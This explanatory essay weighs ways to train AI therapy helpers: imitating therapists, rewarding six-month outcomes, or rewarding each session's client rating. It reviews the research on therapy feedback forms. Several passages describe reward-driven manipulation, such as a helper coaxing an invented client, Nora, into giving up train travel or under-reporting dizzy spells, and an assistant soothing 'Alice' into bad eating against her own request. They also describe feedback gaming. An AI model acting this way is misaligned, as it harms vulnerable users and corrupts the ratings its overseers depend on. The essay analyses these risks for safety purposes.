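# Session-by-session client feedback as a way for AI helpers to adapt: between copying therapists and maximizing outcomes

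## The choice between copying therapists and maximizing outcomes

Some psychotherapists ask their clients to fill in a short questionnaire at every session, either about how life has gone lately or about how well client and therapist are working together. The therapist changes approach when the answers are poor. Measuring progress this way at regular intervals and reporting it to the therapist is called routine outcome monitoring. When client and therapist also discuss the answers and decide together what to change, it is usually called feedback-informed treatment.

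AI systems now hold similar conversations and need some way to learn what makes a good session. A helper, meaning an AI system that supports a person by talking with them over several sessions, could learn by copying what skilled therapists did or by maximizing some later result, such as fewer symptoms. Copying adapts poorly to the individual, and maximizing later results can reward the helper for changing the person instead of helping them. The clinical questionnaires suggest a middle course, in which the helper adapts to the client's own rating of each session and its training takes no account of anything after that rating. Nobody seems to have tested this idea as a whole, so the case for and against it has to come from therapy research, machine-learning experiments and inferences that combine the two.

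### Three helpers for one client

Nora, an invented client, has panic attacks. The worst happened on trains, which she no longer takes. She talks with an AI helper once a week.

The helper follows a policy, a rule that produces the next reply from everything said so far. Training changes the policy using a signal from people, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, divides the methods by what people supply. People can score what the system does, in which case training pushes the policy toward higher scores, or they can demonstrate the task, in which case training brings the system's behavior closer to the demonstrations.

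The score is the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. The horizon, H, is the number of steps of reward that training credits to an action. Training looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where r₁ is the reward immediately after the action, r₂ is the reward one step later, and so on. If H is 1, training is called myopic, because only r₁ counts and later rewards have no effect on how the action is reinforced.

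Nora's helper could come about in three ways.

- Imitation: developers collect transcripts of therapists treating panic, and train a model to produce what the therapist said next.
- Outcome optimization: Nora fills in a symptom questionnaire at the start and again at six months, and the fall in her score is the reward for everything the helper said in between.
- Session feedback: Nora rates each session, and her rating is the reward for that session alone.

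### What the transcripts leave out

One advantage of imitation is that the model isn't trained to get a particular score from Nora, so training gives it no reason to manipulate her. Imitation can also succeed if the examples are good enough. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) describes how a team at Dartmouth College built a chatbot called Therabot. The team first trained it on conversations from peer support websites, and it answered a message about depression by expressing despair itself. They then tried transcripts of educational psychotherapy footage, and the chatbot learned to sound like a therapist. Told that a user felt depressed, it replied "Mm hmm, go on", and by the fifth query it had usually traced the trouble to a parent.

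More than 100 people then spent three years writing scenarios and evidence-based answers. In a trial of the chatbot trained on these, participants with depression had a 51% reduction in symptoms. The comparison group got no treatment, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot's training contributed. The chatbot still learned by imitation, but from better examples, and its results suggest that imitation can work. The problem is with clients who do not resemble anyone in the examples.

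Suppose Nora doesn't much mind the panic itself but dreads fainting on a train with her small son beside her, and no client in the transcripts had that problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) treats the general case. In a situation that no demonstration covers, the learner has no information about what the expert would do, so its choice is in effect arbitrary. A poor choice then leads to further situations that the demonstrations don't cover, and the learner cannot get back on track. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the paper bounds the learner's total shortfall by the number of distinct situations, times the square of the episode's length, divided by the number of demonstrations, so doubling the length allows four times the shortfall. The formula doesn't apply directly to language models, which generalize from one situation to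 similar ones. But the same problem can arise in a conversation when an ill-fitting reply draws an answer that no therapist in the records had to handle.

Nora might tell the helper that it isn't helping. Transcripts include therapists who change their approach when clients complain, so a model that imitates them well will learn to do some of this too. But relying on clients to complain works only part of the time.

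*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that copy an expert without seeing everything the expert saw. Learning from therapy transcripts normally has this problem, because the therapist saw the client's face and had read the file, while the transcript holds only the words. In the paper's simplest experiment, there are five levers, and one of them is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and mostly pulls it. The learner has to work it out from a plus or minus after each pull, which is sometimes wrong. In some settings, a learner trained only on recordings of the expert picks a lever at random and keeps pulling it. It is still doing so after 2,000 pulls, and it is right in one episode out of five.

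The cause is that the learner treats its own pulls as if an expert had made them. In the recordings, every pull came from someone who knew the answer, so a pull was strong evidence about which lever was correct. For example, suppose the expert is right nine times in ten, and three in ten of the pluses and minuses are wrong. By the formulas that Swamy and colleagues give, a learner that pulls a lever at random and sees a minus should lower its belief in that lever from 20% to about 10%. If it reads the pull as an expert's, it raises its belief to about 79% instead and pulls the lever again. If only one signal in a hundred is wrong, the same confused learner lowers its belief to about 8% and tries another lever. This is why Swamy and colleagues found sharp thresholds, where a small change in the setting decides whether the learner adapts or gets stuck.

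Going from levers to therapy requires an inference, but not a large one. The helper suggests slow breathing in week one, more or less out of habit. By week four, its record of the conversation shows a "therapist" who has recommended breathing three times in a row, and in the training transcripts a therapist who did that had reasons. A blunt complaint might break the habit, but if Nora says that it was fine, thanks, the helper will probably suggest breathing again. Training doesn't register the failure in either case, because it uses no data about what happens to Nora.

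Swamy and colleagues also show that the problem can be fixed by training on the learner's own behavior, either with an expert available to correct it or with some other way of learning from the interaction. For Nora, the first option means having a therapist read her sessions and correct her replies. That would work, but it takes therapists' time, which was scarce to begin with.

A study by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues, published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*, gives some idea of how well current chatbots fit their help to the person. A chatbot gave 65 university students one session each of cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Trained raters scored the transcripts out of 66, with 40 counting as adequate. According to Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, the chatbot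 reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. It did better than human therapists at empathy and validation but had difficulty adapting its interventions to the particular participant. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the chatbot's overall competence fell significantly below that of therapists across the earlier studies, though not below that of therapists in the six best-conducted ones. The researchers instructed a general model to act as a therapist and did not train it on transcripts, so the study doesn't directly test imitation, but difficulty adapting to the person is the weakness the argument above would predict.

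### What a six-month reward pays for

Outcome optimization supplies the missing signal. If the standard treatment leaves Nora no better, her score doesn't improve, and training counts that against what the helper did. But the signal is sparse and late. Sessions in Herbener's study averaged 49 messages. At that rate, six months of weekly sessions come to nearly 1,300 messages, and training has only one number to determine which of them helped. That number arrives after Nora's six months are over, so the lesson mostly benefits the next client.

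The larger worry is that Nora's score can fall whether or not she recovers. She might ride trains again and find that the fear fades. She might come to believe that she never cared for the city, take a job within walking distance and stop wanting to go anywhere by train, so she has few attacks. Or the helper might tell her every week that people who are recovering don't dwell on a dizzy spell, until at six months she ticks "rarely" for spells that still happen weekly. All of these earn the same reward, and some may be easier to bring about than recovery. Training will favor whichever earns that reward most reliably, even if the model has no ill will and no idea what it is doing.

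Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

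Carroll and colleagues describe a person's way of judging as something that can change over time, and they ask how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. An influence incentive exists when every best policy changes that development, and so changes the person who gives the reward. If only the final judgment counts, as with Nora's questionnaire at six months, the reward leaves out what she thought beforehand.

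Training the system toward what Nora wants in week one wouldn't fix the problem, because in week one she wants to keep away from trains. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A system trained on his initial preferences would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

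Forbidding all influence would not solve the problem either, because Nora comes to the helper to change. Carroll and colleagues grant that beneficial influence may be the main thing a therapy chatbot offers. The objection to outcome optimization is that the reward does not distinguish exposure from resignation. How often a real model would learn to raise the reward in bad ways is an empirical question that toy examples like Alice's do not settle.

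### The proposal in between

In the middle proposal, Nora fills in a session measure, a short questionnaire about that session or about her week, at every session. Training scores what the helper said in a session by that session's rating alone. It ignores next week's rating, whether she returns, and her symptoms at six months. The helper may use what it remembers from earlier sessions, but training never rewards what it says in one session for improving the rating in a later one.

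The proposal rests on two claims. The information claim is that session ratings carry enough information to personalize help, so if the breathing exercises do nothing for Nora, her ratings will show it soon and clearly enough for the helper to try something else. The incentive claim is that the short horizon removes the incentive to manipulate her. Talking her out of wanting to travel takes months, and if no session gets credit for the ratings of later ones, the helper is not rewarded for that work.

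Either claim could be true without the other. Ratings might be informative but easy to inflate with flattery, or they might be safe to train on but contain almost no useful information, for example because Nora gives everyone nine out of ten. The claims are also in some tension, since a rating that closely tracks how Nora felt in the session will also rise if the helper charmed her.

What counts as "short" also depends on the unit. A session of 49 messages is one step if we count sessions and about two dozen if we count the helper's replies, and a helper can do a good deal of groundwork in half an hour before the client fills in a form. The proposal is therefore myopic from one session to the next, but not within a session.

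Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list personalization among the reasons developers want to train on user feedback. They also describe feedback gaming, in which a model gets good ratings in ways that do not serve the person giving them. And they point out that users may approve of a reply whose harm only shows later, a problem that a short horizon does not fix.

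A brief search found no one who has combined the two claims in this form, though there are some closely related proposals. This one joins clinical work on session ratings with machine-learning work on how the length of the horizon affects influence incentives.

Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2022), in *SupervisorBot*, built software that estimates the quality of the working relationship at each turn of a therapy session by comparing the patient's sentences with the items of a standard questionnaire. A reinforcement-learning system uses these estimates in place of client ratings to learn which treatment strategies to recommend to the human therapist. *Deep Annotation of Therapeutic Working Alliance in Psychotherapy* (2022) uses a similar method, also without client ratings, and lists training chatbots by reinforcement learning as a next step.

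*TheraMind* (2025) comes closer to what a feedback-informed therapist does. After each session, one module assesses from the dialogue how well the method worked, and a language model uses that assessment to choose the method for the next session. If a patient didn't engage with cognitive behavioral techniques, the system may switch to a more client-centered approach. The assessment again comes from software, but here it isn't used as a reward.

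In the most similar study, *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) trained a small, older language model as a counselor in motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people resolve mixed feelings about changing a habit. At each turn the model drafted several replies, and an evaluator scored each on questionnaires about satisfaction with the session and the working relationship. Training then moved the model toward the best draft and away from the worst. The average score rose from 3.45 before training to 3.78 in the best version trained this way. When the evaluator instead scored each draft after five further simulated turns, the best version reached 3.98, but the difference between those two versions was statistically clear only for the working relationship.

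That is roughly training on session ratings, but without a real client. GPT-3.5 played the patients, 96 invented people with smoking or weight problems, and also filled in the questionnaires, whose items include "The therapist made me feel close to it". Its scores agreed moderately with human assessments. Baruch and colleagues worry that a model might learn superficial features the evaluator happens to like, but they do not discuss whether it might learn to manipulate a client. Their look-ahead also conflicts with the middle proposal, because they lengthened the horizon in the hope of better long-term planning, while the proposal keeps it short to protect Nora.

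## How therapists collect and use session ratings, and what trials show

Trials of client feedback to therapists go back to 2001, and most involve one of two systems. The Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS) uses two four-question forms. The Outcome Rating Scale (ORS) gives the progress score, and the Session Rating Scale (SRS) gives the alliance score, the client's rating of the working relationship. The OQ system uses a longer progress questionnaire, the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), and software that warns the therapist when a client is doing worse than expected. Suppose for now that Nora sees a human therapist, as the clients in these trials did.

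### One session with the forms

Nora starts the session by filling in the ORS. It has four ten-centimeter lines: one for how she is doing personally, one for her close relationships, one for work and social life, and one for how she is doing overall. She marks each line, further to the right if things are better. The therapist measures the marks with a ruler and adds the four measurements to get a progress score from 0 to 40.

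Duncan and Reese (2015) describe what happens next in *The Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS)*. The therapist tells Nora her total, explains that adults who score below 25 tend to be looking for help, and asks whether that fits. Then the two of them work out what the marks stand for. The ORS has no question about panic or trains, so the total will track Nora's panic only if she has it in mind when she marks the lines. Clients usually give the lowest mark to the area they came to talk about, and the therapist asks what would have to happen for that mark to move one centimeter to the right. Nora might answer that she would have taken her son somewhere by train.

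A few minutes before the session ends, Nora fills in the SRS, which has four more ten-centimeter lines. They cover whether she felt understood and respected, whether they worked on what mattered to her, whether the therapist's way of working suits her, and how the session went overall. The therapist adds up the marks in front of her, and they discuss the result before she leaves. The therapist thanks her, asks what helped and invites her to speak up if anything could be better. If the score is below 36, the therapist also asks what to do differently.

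The cutoff of 36 on the Session Rating Scale is simply a score that most clients exceed, so a total of 34 out of 40 is low. *The Outcome Rating Scales (ORS) & Session Rating Scales (SRS)* (Low, Miller and Squire, 2012), a guide for youth mental health services in England, tells therapists to ask about any line below 9 and any fall in the total, even a one-point fall that leaves it above the cutoff. The guide describes a low score as a gift from the client, because it gives the therapist a chance to repair something.

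A week later, the next ORS shows whether the client's life has improved. If it hasn't, client and therapist talk about changing the plan. Duncan and Reese schedule these talks. Most clients who benefit show it within three to six sessions, so a client whose score hasn't moved by then has a "checkpoint" conversation about what to try instead. A "last chance" discussion follows between the sixth and ninth sessions and can end with a move to another therapist. Completing, scoring and discussing the forms takes about five minutes per session.

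The OQ system leaves more to the therapist. Before each session, the client answers 45 questions about the past week, such as how often she felt blue. Thirty-six are scored from 0 for "never" to 4 for "almost always", and the nine positively worded questions are scored in reverse, so a high total means the client is doing badly. In *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, Lambert (2015) reports that the software he helped develop delivers its report in about a second. Many therapists then act on the report without discussing the scores with the client.

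| | ORS | SRS | OQ-45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client rates | life lately | the session and the relationship | symptoms, relationships and daily roles in the past week |
| When | start of session | end of session | before session |
| Items | 4 lines | 4 lines | 45 questions |
| Range | 0–40, higher is better | 0–40, higher is better | 0–180, lower is better |
| Cutoff | 25 for adults, 28 for ages 13–17 | 36 | between 63 and 64 |
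| Reliable change | 5 or 6 points | therapists ask about any drop | 14 points |

### When a change in the score means something

Nora's marks will wobble from week to week even if nothing in her life changes. The threshold for reliable change is the smallest difference that measurement error is unlikely to produce, and the usual formula for it is

1.96 × s × √(2 × (1 − r))

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 if it had no measurement error. Lambert gives a reliability of .93 for the OQ-45 and a standard deviation of 18.57 among people who are not in treatment. With those numbers the formula gives 13.6, close to the published 14. With the larger standard deviation among outpatients, 24.82, it gives 18.2.

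So the threshold depends on whose scores go into the formula, and this is also true for the ORS. Low and colleagues put its threshold at 5 points, while Duncan and Reese put it at 6 after analyzing more than 400,000 completed forms. For a Spanish translation tested on 60 outpatients, the threshold was 9.15 points.

The cutoff separates scores typical of people in treatment from scores typical of everyone else. On the OQ-45, the average is about 45 in the community and about 81 among outpatients, and the cutoff lies between the two. A client who changes reliably and also crosses the cutoff counts as recovered. These categories had weaker support for the ORS, at least at first. Lambert and Shimokawa pointed out in *Collecting Client Feedback* (2011) that nobody had checked them against the OQ-45's categories or any other measure.

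### How the software produces an alert

The OQ software compares each client with earlier clients who started out about as distressed. Comparing Nora only with her own first score isn't enough. Clients who benefit usually start improving early, so a client who stays level for a month is already falling behind.

For this comparison, the developers group the records of many past clients by first score and calculate how each group's scores changed from session to session. This gives an expected recovery curve for each level of initial distress. *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas, Wolpert and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundaries around such a curve, within which symptoms normally fluctuate. When a client's symptoms are significantly worse than the curve predicts, the therapist gets an alert that the client is not on track. Lambert estimates that 20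 to 40% of clients go off track at some point.

Therapists seem to need help identifying clients who will get worse. Lambert describes a study by Hannan and colleagues in which 40 therapists predicted, after each session, which of their clients would leave treatment worse off than when they started. The therapists knew that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate and that they were competing with a statistical method. Over three weeks, they named three of 550 clients and were right about one. Forty clients did deteriorate, and the statistical method had identified 36 of them.

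An alert is still not a reliable forecast of harm. In pooled results that Lambert reports from his own group's trials, only 20.1% of not-on-track clients whose therapists received no feedback ended up worse, so about four alerts in five did not precede an actual decline. Another 22.3% had a good outcome. Most of the rest presumably stayed about where they were, which is a poor result for someone who came for help.

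An alert also doesn't show why a client is doing badly, so the OQ system has a second questionnaire that only flagged clients fill in. It has 40 items. The first 11 are about the relationship with the therapist, and the others cover motivation, support from other people and stressful events. The therapist sees which individual items scored poorly, because a poor answer to "My therapist seems glad to see me" is easier to act on than a low average for the relationship. The therapist then uses a decision tree to go through possible causes, including a wrong diagnosis or a need for medication, and find suggestions for what to try. Researchers call the questionnaire and the tree clinical support tools. According to Lambert, about a third of flagged clients have problems within the therapy, a third have problems outside it, and a third have both.

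### Six sessions with Nora

Nora's scores might go as follows if her therapist used the ORS and SRS together with an alert. All the numbers are invented, including the cutoff below which the software would flag her.

| Session | Progress score (ORS) | Alert if below | Alliance score (SRS) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | – | 37.3 | They practice slow breathing |
| 2 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 37.6 | More breathing |
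| 3 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 34.3 | Nora marks "goals and topics" at 7.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 36.9 | Alert, new plan |
| 5 | 21.7 | 19.3 | 37.8 | They review a first short train ride |
| 6 | 25.8 | 20.0 | 38.2 | They plan longer rides |

In the second session, the progress score has risen by 0.7, which is noise, and the alliance score is above the cutoff, so the therapist carries on with the breathing. At the end of the third session, the alliance score drops by 3.3 points, and the low rating is for goals and topics. When the therapist asks about it, Nora says that the breathing is fine, but that her real fear is fainting on a train with her son beside her. She might not have mentioned this in the session without the form.

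At the start of the fourth session, her life hasn't changed yet, and her progress score falls below the boundary. She is only 1.2 points below where she began, well within measurement error, so a comparison with her first score would show no reliable change. Her lack of improvement triggers the alert. She and the therapist drop the breathing as the main method and plan a one-stop ride with her sister.

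By the sixth session Nora's score has risen 7.4 points and passed 25. That gain is a reliable change by Duncan and Reese's threshold but not by the Spanish one.

Nora's case alone can't show whether the forms improved her therapy. Alerts flag clients at a low point, when people often improve whatever anyone does. Nora might also have mentioned the fainting in session five without any form. To find out what feedback adds, researchers have to compare clients whose therapists see the scores with similar clients whose therapists never do.

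### What feedback adds on average

Researchers usually report the difference between the two groups as an effect size, written d or g. It is the difference in average improvement, or sometimes in final scores, divided by the standard deviation. Lambert puts the typical effect size at about 0.6 for therapy compared with a waiting list, and between 0 and 0.2 for one active therapy compared with another.

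De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, pooled 58 studies with 21,699 clients and found an effect size of 0.15 on symptoms, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.20. Given the spread of OQ-45 scores among outpatients, that is slightly less than 4 points on the 180-point scale. It also means that a randomly chosen client whose therapist had feedback would do better than a randomly chosen client whose therapist did not about 54% of the time. Another meta-analysis, covering 31 randomized trials with common mental disorders, found an effect size of 0.14.

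Feedback also reduced dropout slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.19 in its favor. If 25% of clients would normally drop out, about 22% would with feedback. The dropout count is rough because it includes people who left the study as well as people who left therapy.

In theory, feedback should help most with clients who are not on track. A therapist who learns that a client is improving as expected has no reason to change the treatment, and in Lambert's first trials feedback did little for clients who were on track. Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber (2018), in *Collecting and Delivering Progress Feedback*, reviewed 24 studies of the OQ system and PCOMS. For the OQ system, they found an effect of 0.14 over all clients, 0.33 for those not on track, and 0.49 for those not on track when therapists also had the support tools. For PCOMS, the effect over all clients was 0.40.

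Other estimates for clients not on track are lower. The meta-analysis of 31 trials gave 0.29. A 2016 review by Kendrick and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, found no overall effect but an effect of 0.22 for clients not on track. De Jong and colleagues' 2021 estimate was 0.17, nearly the same as their figure for all clients.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the reviewers counted studies. Five of the OQ studies took place at the same college counseling center and compared their clients with parts of the same control group. If that control group happened to do badly, feedback would look more effective in all five, so de Jong and colleagues merged them into a single result. They criticize the 2018 review for not correcting for this overlap in two studies with especially large effects, both of which used the support tools. The 0.49 is therefore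 probably too high. Even so, the 2025 review by de Jong and colleagues concludes that effects for clients not on track are larger with the tools, at 0.35 to 0.49.

Some of the benefit of feedback may be shorter treatment. Kendrick and colleagues found that feedback affected how long treatment lasted for clients who were on track. *Routine outcome monitoring and clinical feedback in psychotherapy* (McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Delgadillo and colleagues in which clients did about as well with feedback as without it, but in fewer sessions. That study compared cohorts without randomizing clients.

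### Who ran the trials, and what they measured

PCOMS is closest to the middle proposal for Nora's helper, because every client rates every session. Its early trials were impressive. In a study of 205 couples, clients whose therapists used the forms gained 8.27 points on the ORS, compared with 3.11 for the others. Across the randomized trials that Duncan and Reese list, effect sizes range from 0.28 in group therapy to 0.54.

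Duncan co-owns the copyright in the forms and receives royalties when organizations license them. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the OQ software. Both are open about this, and the people who invent a treatment are normally the first to test it. But researchers who believe in a treatment tend to get better results with it, an effect known as researcher allegiance. Lambert himself gives the example of cognitive behavioral therapy, whose small advantage over humanistic therapies disappeared when reviewers accounted for which treatment the researchers favored.

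Østergård, Randa and Hougaard (2018), in *The effect of using the Partners for Change Outcome Management System*, pooled 18 studies with 2,910 participants and found an overall effect size of 0.27. The effect was 0.45 in counseling settings and 0.10 in psychiatric settings, where it could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the counseling studies came from researchers with an allegiance to PCOMS and used the ORS as their only outcome measure, so their positive results may be biased.

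Using the ORS as both the feedback tool and the outcome measure could make feedback look more effective than it is. By the end of therapy, a client in the feedback group has filled in the form every week, watched the therapist add it up, and talked about what it would take to move the marks to the right. She knows what a higher score means to both of them, and she might mark a little higher for that reason alone. Clients in the comparison group haven't had those conversations.

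*Feedback-informed treatment* (Pejtersen, Viinholt and Hansen, 2020) dealt with this by excluding studies that measured well-being only with the ORS. The six remaining randomized trials showed an effect of 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.23. So PCOMS may have no effect on well-being, or one as large as the 0.15 that de Jong and colleagues found for feedback in general, but an effect of 0.45 looks unlikely.

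Two results are hard to explain by familiarity with a form. In a trial with soldiers in group treatment for substance abuse, commanding officers rated soldiers in the feedback group higher without knowing who was in which group. In the couples study, more of the feedback couples were still together six months later. But Duncan co-wrote both studies, so independent teams would need to repeat them.

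The OQ trials are also open to this objection. In most feedback studies, the measure that therapists see is also the main outcome, according to the 2025 review by de Jong and colleagues. They add that many of the trials were too small to detect the modest effects that researchers should now expect.

A trial in Chile bears most directly on session ratings, because it tested different kinds of feedback separately. Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano (2018), in *In Psychotherapy With Severe Patients Discouraging News May Be Worse Than No News*, randomly assigned 547 clients to five conditions, in which their therapists received no feedback, feedback on symptoms, on the alliance, or on both, or Lambert's progress report. None of the feedback affected symptoms, attendance or the alliance, even among clients who were not on track.

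### Why the same scores help in one clinic and not in another

In a trial by Brattland, at the other extreme from the Chilean result, clients were 2.5 times as likely to make progress if their therapists used outcome monitoring, according to *Attitudes of Mental Health Professionals Towards the Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring* (2025). The forms differ somewhat between trials, but how therapists use them probably matters more.

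In a Dutch trial, only about half of the therapists actively used the feedback, and only their clients benefited. In an American trial with two sites, one site never properly implemented the feedback system, and it had no effect there. De Jong and colleagues discuss both trials, among others, in their 2021 meta-analysis. The Dutch result may not be due to feedback alone, since therapists who read their feedback reports may also be better therapists in other ways.

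Delgadillo and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 2018 that tried to isolate the effect of alerts. Only one group of therapists could see the risk signals, and clients who were not on track did better in that group. But de Jong and colleagues note in their 2025 review that these therapists had also learned to work out obstacles to improvement with their supervisors. That training may have contributed as much to the better results as the signals did. The reviewers take the Chilean trial as a sign that alerts can demoralize therapists who get no guidance on how to respond.

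In another trial from the same review, therapists estimated at the first, fifth and tenth sessions how likely each client was to improve. Those without feedback were too optimistic every time. Therapists who received scores without warnings stayed just as optimistic, though their clients did better. Those who received warnings and support tools had lowered their estimates by the tenth session, and their clients also did better. So alerts may work partly by making therapists less optimistic. Such optimism is common. Lambert cites a survey in which 90% of therapists placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession.

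More elaborate systems tailor the advice as well as the alert. McAleavey and colleagues describe the Trier Treatment Navigator, German software that recommends a treatment strategy for each client at the start and adjusts its alert threshold as therapy goes on. In a trial with 538 clients, those whose therapists followed the recommended strategy for the first ten sessions did better by about 0.3. This compares therapists who followed the advice with those who didn't, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

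Recent research has mostly focused on how to get therapists to use the scores well. The Center for Psychotherapy Research's *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025) summarizes an analysis of 47 qualitative studies, which concluded that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists work the measures into their sessions. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* (2026) also stresses therapists' ability to interpret feedback and the chance to discuss it with a supervisor who knows the method.

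There is less new evidence on outcomes. *Depression and Anxiety Outcomes in a Technology-Enabled Psychotherapy Practice*, a 2025 cohort study, followed 2,984 clients whose therapists had regular scores and decision-support software. By the twelfth session, 71.3% had improved meaningfully, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have improved without the scores. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* (Schiepek and Wackernagel, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which clients rate themselves every day and discuss the resulting graphs with their therapist at least every second session. Each therapist treats some clients with feedback and some without. The trial had enrolled 22 of its planned 100 clients, and results are due in 2027.

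### The score as something to interpret

Lambert describes an older therapist whose client, a student about to marry, kept asking what he thought of wedding gowns. He took this as a way of avoiding her fears about marriage. Then she went off track, and the second questionnaire showed that she lacked social support. He reconsidered her questions about gowns and realized that her parents disapproved of the match and that her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. He suggested a session with the parents. Neither questionnaire had covered gowns or her mother, and it took someone who knew the client to connect them with her scores.

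In all the trials, a person handles this step. De Jong and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis included only studies in which a clinician or client received information about progress, so its 0.15 is the effect of giving people that information. The instructions to therapists are often loose. In *Effects of a leadership-focused implementation strategy on uptake of digital measurement-based care* (2026), a trial of ways to get clinics to use the OQ system, therapists were to look at the scores within a week of each session, share them with families as they saw fit and use them to inform their decisions.

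Duncan and Reese encourage supervisors to look at a therapist's average scores, but they warn against letting a trainee's grades, or anyone's pay raise or continued employment, depend on them.

A reward in machine learning is much more like the pay raise. In training under the middle proposal, Nora's 34.3 would count against everything the helper said in the third session. Her therapist, who wasn't trying to maximize anything, responded to the same score by asking her a question.

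None of these trials tested a system that maximizes the ratings. They more closely support a helper that reads the scores and decides what to do about them, but even then the results from human therapists may not apply to an AI. Feedback seems to help therapists partly by correcting their own optimism, and an AI helper might start out either less or more optimistic about Nora than a therapist would.

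## What a session rating measures and where it departs from benefit

The value of training a helper on Nora's ratings depends on how closely they track benefit, meaning lasting improvement in the client's life, and on whether they still track it once the helper is optimizing for higher ratings.

### What a correlation of 0.28 is worth

The link between ratings of the alliance during therapy and how clients are doing at the end is well established but weak. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients and found an average correlation of .278, with a confidence interval from .256 to .299. (A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings predicted outcomes perfectly, and 0 that they didn't predict them at all.) Better alliances went with worse outcomes in only 2% of the samples. Earlier meta-analyses found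 correlations between .21 and .29.

The ratings account for about 8% of the differences in outcome (the square of the correlation), according to *Psychotherapy Works*. For ratings from early in therapy, *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of 5%.

The correlation also gives a prediction for a single client:

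expected benefit = 0.28 × rating

Both quantities are in standard deviations from the average. If Nora rates the alliance one standard deviation above average, we should expect her to benefit 0.28 standard deviations more than the average client. Given the spread of OQ-45 scores among outpatients, that is about 7 points, half of what counts as a reliable change. Her actual result could easily be far from this prediction. If ratings and outcomes follow bell curves, the client with the higher rating will do better in about 59% of randomly chosen pairs.

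If a helper raises Nora's rating by one standard deviation, she will gain the extra 0.28 only if better ratings lead to better outcomes, and part of the correlation may have other causes. Hopeful clients might like their therapists more and also recover faster. Clients who already feel better after two sessions might credit the therapist. Flückiger and colleagues report that neither the client's initial severity nor the type of therapy seems to affect the link much, which makes those two unlikely explanations but doesn't rule out others. If other causes accounted for half the correlation, Nora would gain 0.14, and only if the helper raised her rating in the same way a good therapist would.

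In the 2018 meta-analysis, Flückiger and colleagues also express the correlation between alliance and outcome as an effect size of 0.579. This isn't comparable to the 0.15 for giving therapists feedback, because it only restates the correlation, and nobody assigned the clients to good or bad alliances.

The source of a high rating may matter too. Some clients rate everyone highly, some therapists get high ratings from nearly everyone, and sometimes a client and a therapist might suit each other unusually well. *Psychotherapy Works* cites meta-analytic evidence that therapists with better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found otherwise for young people in mental health and addiction care. Therapists whom clients generally rated highly had no better outcomes, but clients who rated their therapist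 more highly than that therapist's other clients did tended to have better outcomes.

If this were also true of AI helpers, a manner that pleases everyone would raise ratings without helping anyone. Only a good fit with the individual would help, which would be encouraging for personalization. But the youth study couldn't separate good fit from a client's general habit of giving high ratings, and *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier findings on therapists as mixed.

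### Comparing Nora with herself

Most of these studies measured the alliance once per client and compared clients with each other. But a helper that adapts to Nora needs to know whether this session was better for her than her sessions usually are. Comparisons between clients don't establish that her ratings would show this, because clients with good alliances could do better overall even if the ups and downs in each client's ratings were pure noise.

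Flückiger and colleagues (2020) analyzed session-by-session records of 5,350 clients from 17 earlier studies. Clients usually rated their symptoms at the start of a session and the alliance at the end, so the researchers could tell which rating came first. Over the first seven sessions, clients who rated the alliance higher than usual tended to report milder symptoms than usual at the next session. When clients arrived with milder symptoms than usual, they also tended to rate the alliance higher at the end of that session.

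This gives some support to the information claim, because a session's rating helps predict how the client will be doing a week later. But the rating also depends on the week before. If Nora's sister comes to stay and she has a good week, she will probably rate the next session higher regardless of what the helper does, and training will reinforce whatever the helper said.

Kamp, Blanker and colleagues (2024), in *The additional value of self-reflection and feedback on therapy outcome*, indicate how large this effect is on the two short forms. Among 131 clients of a Dutch clinic, each extra point on the ORS went with 0.12 extra points on the SRS, so a week ten points better would go with a session rating about one point higher. That is small, but so are most changes in the SRS. Because these clients filled in both forms at the end of the session, a good session may also have improved their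 view of the week.

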